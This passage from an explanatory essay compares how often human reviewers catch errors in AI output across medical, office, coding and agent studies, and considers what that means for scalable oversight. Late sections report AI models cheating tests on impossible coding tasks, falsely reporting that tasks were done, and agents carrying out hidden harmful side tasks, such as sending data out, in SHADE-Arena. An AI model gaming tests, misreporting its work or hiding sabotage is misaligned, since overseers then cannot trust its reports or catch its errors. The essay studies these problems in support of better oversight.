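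The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex could not correct. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or lower-risk patients could explain both falls.

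Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days without AI because they had come to expect its help. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, keep the others as a comparison and follow the same doctors for longer. To test oversight directly, it would also have to count the growths that the AI missed and how many of those the doctors found.

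## Laboratory results compared with workplace results

Laboratory experiments can have random assignment, known errors and sometimes a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer, all of which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. But they leave out the deadlines, background knowledge and consequences of real work, and their catch rates could be too high or too low for the workplace depending on how much these matter.

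### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For each case, they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

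These averages understate the effect of each error, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered the score on the other three by about 23 points. By the same reasoning, the share of correct top diagnoses in the three flawed cases fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62% if those cases were no harder than the others. This 62% is the closest figure to a catch rate, but it includes physicians who never saw the wrong advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research.

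Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would have lowered scores in the same way. The trial, registered as *Trust or Verify?*, can't rule this out, because both groups got their suggestions from ChatGPT. Testing it would require a control group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, from a senior colleague. If that group's score fell just as far, the problem would be misleading advice in general, but if it fell less, the difference would measure automation bias. A group with no advice would show how many cases the physicians could have solved alone.

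The experiments with managers and teachers varied only the label on a draft or a mark, and the AI label made little difference on average, which gives the reply some support. It hardly matters to a patient whether a textbook would have misled the doctor too, but it does affect the choice of remedy, because telling staff to distrust AI helps only if they trust it more than they trust other sources. A 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians added a warning signal, but such a signal could work whichever explanation is right, so testing one does not settle the dispute.

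### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In a German experiment, half the participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Of the 48 participants, 18 were students. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

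In the last ten recordings, every AI recommendation was wrong, so the share of correct answers is the catch rate. It was 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cognitive forcing, which required participants to answer before seeing the recommendation, did not help. Those participants ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Yet their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. They had identified some of the sounds correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

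Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes in the system, even though the last block gave them an extra clue by pairing each heart sound with a picture from a different recording. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, though they call this interpretation tentative.

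Participants also made the opposite mistake and must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations. This range follows from their accuracy, which was 81% compared with the AI's 90%, and depends on how often they caught its single error.

Experience helps to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced rated 46% correctly. Both groups rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right.

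### Figures taken from company reports

Much office checking involves comparing a figure with its source. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, using greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made. Four of the seven figures they scored were wrong.

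The catch rate depended mostly on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for which emissions count. On another table, 79% of participants rejected a correct suggestion. Recognizing that it was correct required knowledge of two accounting methods for purchased electricity.

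Offering a bonus made no difference, but the bonus was only £0.75 and only the most accurate 10% received it, so an average participant could expect to gain about 7.5 pence. The result is weak evidence about jobs in which someone can lose their job for missing an error.

Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to report errors, but no worse at recognizing them. A firm that requires a written reason for every override might see the same pattern.

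### Checking the work of agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. Participants could run the agent's code as well as read it. In a third of the tasks, the code passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. In one billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

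Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

In 65 of the 71 cases participants did more than run the required checks, so laziness does not explain the misses well. But often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of those they did not recognize it. Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects that had a confidence rating.

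A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed in the task just before, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used natural errors rather than seeded ones. An agent browsed the web to answer questions such as which membership would be cheaper, and 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether its answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw some answers with the agent's ordinary log and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence.

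Overall accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each. Accuracy improved only because false alarms fell from two to none. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

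### The figures side by side

There are few comparable workplace numbers for language models. The closest come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an audit of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 2024 and judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them. Sixty-seven harmful recommendations reached the final record. If each belonged to a different patient visit, clinicians kept the harmful advice out of 48 of the 115 records, or 42%. But they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so they may have avoided some harmful advice merely by ignoring the software. In 118 visits, the advice removed a risk that was in the clinician's first notes.

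The table sets these results beside those from earlier sections. An asterisk marks a figure that is not directly comparable with the others.

| Study and setting | Errors | Prevalence | Did reviewers know of a test? | Catch rate or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Live work** | | | | |
| Buser and colleagues, covert airport tests | Seeded | Very low | No | 79%* |
| Kenyan clinic audit, language model advice | Natural | 8% of visits | No test | 42%* |
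| De-Arteaga and colleagues, wrong child-protection flags | Natural | About 4% of flags | No test | 43% |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, cash bail advice | Natural | Unknown | Probably | 48% overridden* |
| Luthra and colleagues, X-ray agents | Natural | Unknown | Not a test | 5–26% of logged errors* |
| **Staged work** | | | | |
| Dell'Acqua, recruiters with the 85% AI | Natural | 15% | No | About 52% |
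| Wiles and colleagues, managers | Seeded | High | Yes, a study | 41% |
| Anthropic, dangerous command | Seeded | One per session | Yes, an evaluation | 14% |
| **Laboratory** | | | | |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, spacecraft simulation | Seeded | 1 in 6 or 1 in 21 | Yes, a study | 88% |
| Qazi and colleagues, invented cases | Seeded | 50% | Yes, a study | About 62%* |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Seeded | 30% | Yes, a study | 20–46%* |
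| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds, last block | Seeded | 100% | Yes, a study | 58% |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions figures | Seeded | 57% | Yes, a study | 31–82% by error type |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden code defects | Seeded | 33% | Yes, a study | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, web agent | Natural | 50% | Yes, a study | 54% |

The airport figure involves no AI output. The bail figure mixes overrides of good advice with overrides of bad advice, and the X-ray figures leave out every error that nobody caught. The radiologists' figure counts only correct ratings, so it misses any case where someone rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating.

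Most laboratory catch rates are near or above 50%, while most from live and staged workplace tests are below 50%. But catch rates vary by more than this within single experiments. In one, the same people caught 82% of one kind of wrong figure and 31% of another. A difference between two studies' catch rates is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of the setting, unless the studies used similar errors.

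### What pushes laboratory figures up

Errors are far more common in experiments than at work, which could affect the share that reviewers catch. In Lijo's model of checking effort, with the values used earlier, reviewers who know the error rate would catch 98% of errors if half the outputs were wrong, 58% if 2% were, and 15% if 1% were.

The model assumes that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong, but in a short experiment they may not. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice when the AI stopped giving any correct answers. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three correct suggestions first and the other half three wrong ones, and this had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. Frequent errors may therefore inflate laboratory catch rates less than the model predicts. Reviewers could still stop looking for errors after months of nearly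 flawless output, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

Laboratory participants also have one task and time set aside for it. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, a number a busy developer might reach in a day.

Researchers also tend to choose errors that people can find. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 experts from Taiwanese universities rated teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores. The researchers planted 26 wrong scores, each at least two points off, and kept only errors that the experts could verify from the video. This is fair to the experts, but it excludes errors that a reviewer at work could not recognize.

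### What pushes them down

Laboratory participants usually have only the information on the screen. The heart-sound participants had no patient to examine, whereas the child-protection staff in Allegheny and Colorado had information about each family besides the score.

Access to other information isn't always enough to catch errors. The people checking the web agent could search the internet freely and still missed nearly half of its wrong answers. They had about five minutes for each answer, and some said they would check even less in everyday life.

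Low stakes probably reduce effort as well. One participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check a serious one more. People at work have more to lose from an error, but also from a missed deadline, so higher stakes do not necessarily lead them to check more.

Unfamiliar tools also put participants at a disadvantage. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how their first three solutions had turned out. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. The first round alone would have made them look much less capable. However, reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

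### Does the laboratory exaggerate failure?

The child-protection staff in Allegheny caught 43% of the wrong flags, which is no better than most of the laboratory results. They did better with scores that were too low. That could support the view that reviewers catch more errors at work than in the laboratory, but the staff may have done better only because those families were visibly at higher risk.

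Comparisons of similar staff doing the same job suggest the opposite. Airport screeners scored higher on projected items than in covert tests, and the Montreal doctors found more adenomas when an assistant was filming them. However, neither comparison involved checking AI output.

Laboratory studies therefore probably overstate reviewers' failures in some jobs and understate them in others. A laboratory task is likely to overstate them if it removes knowledge that staff have about a case and the AI does not. Laboratory figures are more likely to be too optimistic for someone who approves fluent drafts or routine commands all day, with few errors to find and little outside information.

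The accounting firm could measure the gap by giving its reviewers the same kinds of seeded error in three settings: a quiet session in which half the drafts are wrong, a quiet session in which 2% are wrong, and ordinary work in which 2% are wrong. Comparing the two quiet sessions would show the effect of how common errors are, and comparing the second with ordinary work would show the combined effect of deadlines, interruptions and real clients.

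Cost helps explain why researchers rarely run the middle condition. A reviewer who checks 20 drafts a day needs 20 working days to encounter 200 errors if half the drafts are wrong, but 500 days if only 2% are. Studying ordinary work also takes 500 days of reviewing, but the firm is already paying for that time.

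## Implications for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people supervise other AI systems, but every method relies on human judgement somewhere. In training, people rate a model's answers, or rate a sample that another AI uses to learn how to rate them. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. A critic model lists possible flaws in an output, and a person confirms or dismisses them. Some methods split a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer. After release, AI monitors can read everything a system does while people audit a sample.

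These methods work only if people judge well enough, AI help raises their catch rate, and people and AI mostly miss different errors. People must also stay alert when errors become rare, and results on planted errors must hold for natural errors and for errors that an AI hides on purpose. Ordinary businesses depend on much the same assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

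### Judging well enough

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that current methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. That assumption is reasonable for questions such as whether a quotation matches its source. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more capable model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting up such a task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often that is true.

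Using more raters removes some mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If five raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the same sentences misled many raters. Training on many people's ratings can cancel out random mistakes, but it will reinforce the mistakes that raters share.

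People can also notice an error without being able to correct it. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked a web agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Noticing an error is enough for a rater who only marks answers as bad, but not for one who writes better answers for the model to learn from.

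### AI help and the catch rate

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item unaided, three with one form of AI help and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group.

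Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. In one form of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and filled in its high-confidence answers. The table compares the groups' accuracy with and without help.

| Form of help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
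|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Help hardly changed raters' overall accuracy, but raters with help were right much less often when the model was wrong. In one item, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters judged this deceptive. Sonnet's leading candidate was that the chatbot was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the candidates agreed, although another candidate was correct.

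Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they cannot confirm from their records that they assigned raters to the conditions at random. The raters who had help may have differed from those who did not. But if they had simply been less able, they should have done worse even on the items the model got right. Copying the model explains why they did better on those items and worse on the ones it got wrong.

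Other features of the study limit how far the figures apply elsewhere. The raters were non-experts from Prolific, an online pool. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the items were much harder for AI than everyday work. Both models were also much weaker than the strongest current ones. "Wrong" refers to the answer a model gave by itself, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. On questions that called for web searches, for instance, the model could search when it answered alone but not when it helped raters.

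The robot tasks come closest to measuring a true catch rate, because raters had to accept or refuse each plan. Unaided groups refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while groups with help refused 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the form of help. The groups with help also accepted more of the safe plans, so the help may have made them more lenient rather than worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks unaided, so the comparison is less certain.

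#### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output have this effect by showing different parts to nine groups of raters, while a tenth group worked without its help. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

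Raters who saw only web searches and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when it was right, at about 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A display that argued for both answers, like a short debate, neither helped nor hurt.

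The benefit did not last once raters had more practice. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. A company that tests AI help on new raters may therefore overestimate how much it helps experienced ones.

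Earlier research on AI critics and debate also found mixed results, according to Jain and colleagues. CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. So AI help can raise the catch rate, but developers cannot assume it will.

### Shared misses

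Suppose a person misses 20% of errors and an AI checker misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% × 10% = 2% of errors. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is

*P*(both miss) = *ab* + *φ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *φ* is the correlation between misses. It is 0 when misses are independent and positive when they overlap.

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the mistakes of unaided groups and those of a model, and 0.60 between the mistakes of Sonnet and Gemini. With a correlation of 0.41, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.41 × 0.12, so about 6.9% of errors would go undetected. The table also shows how many of the errors that the AI checker missed would be caught by the other reviewer.

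| Correlation | Errors that both miss | AI checker's misses that the other reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.0% | 80% |
| 0.41 (people and a model) | 6.9% | 31% |
| 0.60 (two models) | 9.2% | 8% |

The correlations are borrowed from that study for illustration. They describe mistakes on all items, most of them difficult, rather than failures to catch wrong outputs in a real workplace. They may also be too high, because Shi and colleagues required only 90% of a dataset's reference answers to be correct. When a person and a model both give the right answer to a mislabelled item, both are counted as wrong.

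By the same formula, AI help can improve the reviewer but weaken the combined check. The published shares imply that the correlation rose to about 0.62 when raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers. If such help cut the person's miss rate from 20% to 15% but raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.62, the share of errors that both miss would rise from 6.9% to 8.1%.

People catch errors that AI misses. On 12.7% of all items, unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. The groups corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. In the X-ray experiments that Luthra and colleagues recorded, the agents often diagnosed faults from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. In two of the three sessions, the scientist and the lead agent caught similar numbers of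 errors that others had introduced.

#### Choosing whom to believe

When a person and an AI disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. Always choosing correctly between the groups' answers and Sonnet's would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between answers across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and answer sources. Even the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. In the tasks about deception and unsafe actions, several rules each failed to use about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% to 4% in the other tasks.

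Jain and colleagues had more success by sending people only the AI's low-confidence sentences. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Combining it with majority votes from unaided raters raised this to 89.3%, and using votes from raters who saw the quotations instead raised it to 91.3%. Practice may account for some of the second increase, because unaided raters helped the system reach 90.3% in a later round.

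The approach cannot correct errors that the AI is confident about. The published accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which 111 were among the 280 sentences people checked. No one checked the other 125, which make up about three quarters of the errors left in the best combined result. An oversight system that sends people the doubtful cases should also send them a random sample of the confident ones.

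Overlap matters even more when a decision depends on many pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But that chance would be about one in ten if they all relied on the same assumption and it had a 10% chance of being false. A reviewer could therefore check each paper carefully and still approve an unsafe model.

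### Vigilance when errors are rare

The experiments with online raters cannot show whether people stay alert when errors are rare, because their errors were common. In the study by Shi and colleagues, for example, Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the items. Other evidence is discouraging. People tend to miss rare targets, recruiters spent less time checking a better AI, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But none of this evidence covers months of nearly flawless output.

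Adding AI reviewers may not solve the problem of missed errors. The AI reviewers that Lijo tested mostly checked either every line of a draft or none. They began checking when the share of drafts with errors was close to 4.5%, the point at which checking became worthwhile at the costs they were given. In a related experiment, the reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from not looking. A developer can instruct an AI to check every line regardless of cost, which is harder to enforce with people. But if a person and an AI both skip outputs that look routine, they will miss some of the same errors.

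As output grows, reviewers also have less attention for each item. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to produce so much work that people will have to review it quickly. A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

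AI companies could plant errors in the outputs that people rate for training, so that errors stay common, much as airports insert fake threats into X-ray images. Planting errors would be easier here than in a hospital or an accounting firm, because an error planted in a rating task harms nobody as long as software removes that rating before training.

### From planted errors to hidden ones

Reviewers may already catch planted errors more often than natural ones, as the airport results suggest, and training the model can widen the gap. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards a model for work that people approve, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those people are least likely to notice.

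Suppose a model makes 50 obvious and 50 subtle errors in 1,000 outputs, and a rater catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often the rater catches it, 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain. The rater is as skilled as before but now catches only 28% of errors. Total errors have fallen from 100 to 45, but the number the rater misses has fallen only from 45 to about 33. A company that kept planting the original mix of errors to test the rater would still report a catch rate of 55%.

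AI errors may also differ from human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI doing research that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check file names.

An AI that hides an error on purpose is even harder to imitate. SHADE-Arena, one of the datasets in the study by Shi and colleagues, contains records of AI agents that may be carrying out a harmful side task. Unaided groups judged about 61% of 105 records correctly, with a margin of error of roughly ten points; guessing would give 50%. This figure measures overall accuracy, not the catch rate. Some reference answers may also be wrong. In one record labelled innocent, the researchers found that the agent had sent data out.

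Natural errors are already hard to distinguish from hidden ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task 29% of the time. Either model's output could mislead a reviewer even if the model had no secret goal. To prepare for such cases, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team instruct an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would test reviewers against deliberately concealed errors, although a future AI might conceal them better.

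### What human review is for

People disagree about what to do with reviewers who miss many errors. Jain and colleagues expect human review to remain valuable even if AI raters become more accurate overall, because people decide what counts as a good outcome, guard against an AI rater that sabotages the ratings, and may notice weaknesses that AI raters share. The field evidence gives this view some support. Staff at the Allegheny hotline corrected many wrong scores because they had information that the software had failed to retrieve.

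Supporters of human review should accept a test on errors that an AI checker has already missed. A company could plant 100 of these errors in its reviewers' ordinary queue and have the reviewers decide before seeing any AI verdict. With the miss rates used above, reviewers should catch about 80 if their misses are independent of the AI's, and about 31 if the correlation is 0.41. If they flagged these errors no more often than correct outputs, they would add no useful check.

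Ben Green (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. As a result, Green argues, the policies create a "false sense of security," make faulty algorithms seem legitimate, and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

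Many of the catch rates measured so far support Green's doubts about reviewers. The child-protection trial in Colorado is evidence against extending those doubts to all reviewers, because social workers who saw the risk scores seemed to depart from the scores for good reasons. The claim about false security is harder to assess because it concerns the officials who adopt an algorithm, not the people who check its output.

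Those who side with Green should accept a trial in which an agency randomly sends some of an algorithm's decisions to a reviewer and approves the rest automatically. The decisions would have to be low-risk and reversible, and take effect only after specialists have had time to audit both groups. If review prevents enough harm, after subtracting any it causes, to justify its cost, it provides more than reassurance in that service. A second experiment could show officials the same algorithm and error record, but tell only half of them that a person will review every decision. The reassurance is false if that promise makes officials accept more errors than reviewers actually remove.

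Others would have people audit the whole system instead of checking each output. In Allegheny, an auditor comparing a sample of scores with the original records might have found the fault that staff overlooked. If a fault affects a share *p* of outputs and an auditor recognizes it with probability *c*, the chance of finding it by reading *n* random outputs is 1 − (1 − *pc*)^*n*. An auditor who reads 200 outputs and recognizes the fault 80% of the time has a 96% chance of finding one that affects 2% of outputs, but less than a 2% chance of finding one that affects 1 in 10,000. Auditing therefore suits common faults with limited consequences but is a poor defence against rare errors that could be disastrous.

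An audit may also come too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, and that checking finished outputs does not reliably catch errors. It therefore calls for people to supervise agents while they work. Developers who approve nearly every command an agent proposes already do a version of this, so real-time supervision will not help unless people concentrate on fewer, more important decisions.

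A company could compare checking with auditing by randomly assigning teams to each and giving both the same number of staff hours. Checkers would review every output briefly, while auditors would examine a random sample in depth and have the power to stop the system. The company would plant isolated errors, as well as a fault that affects 2% of outputs, and hold all the work in a release queue. It would then count the errors each group let through and the days until someone reported the fault. People would still need to check each output if the isolated errors that auditors let through would do more harm than they prevented by finding the fault sooner.
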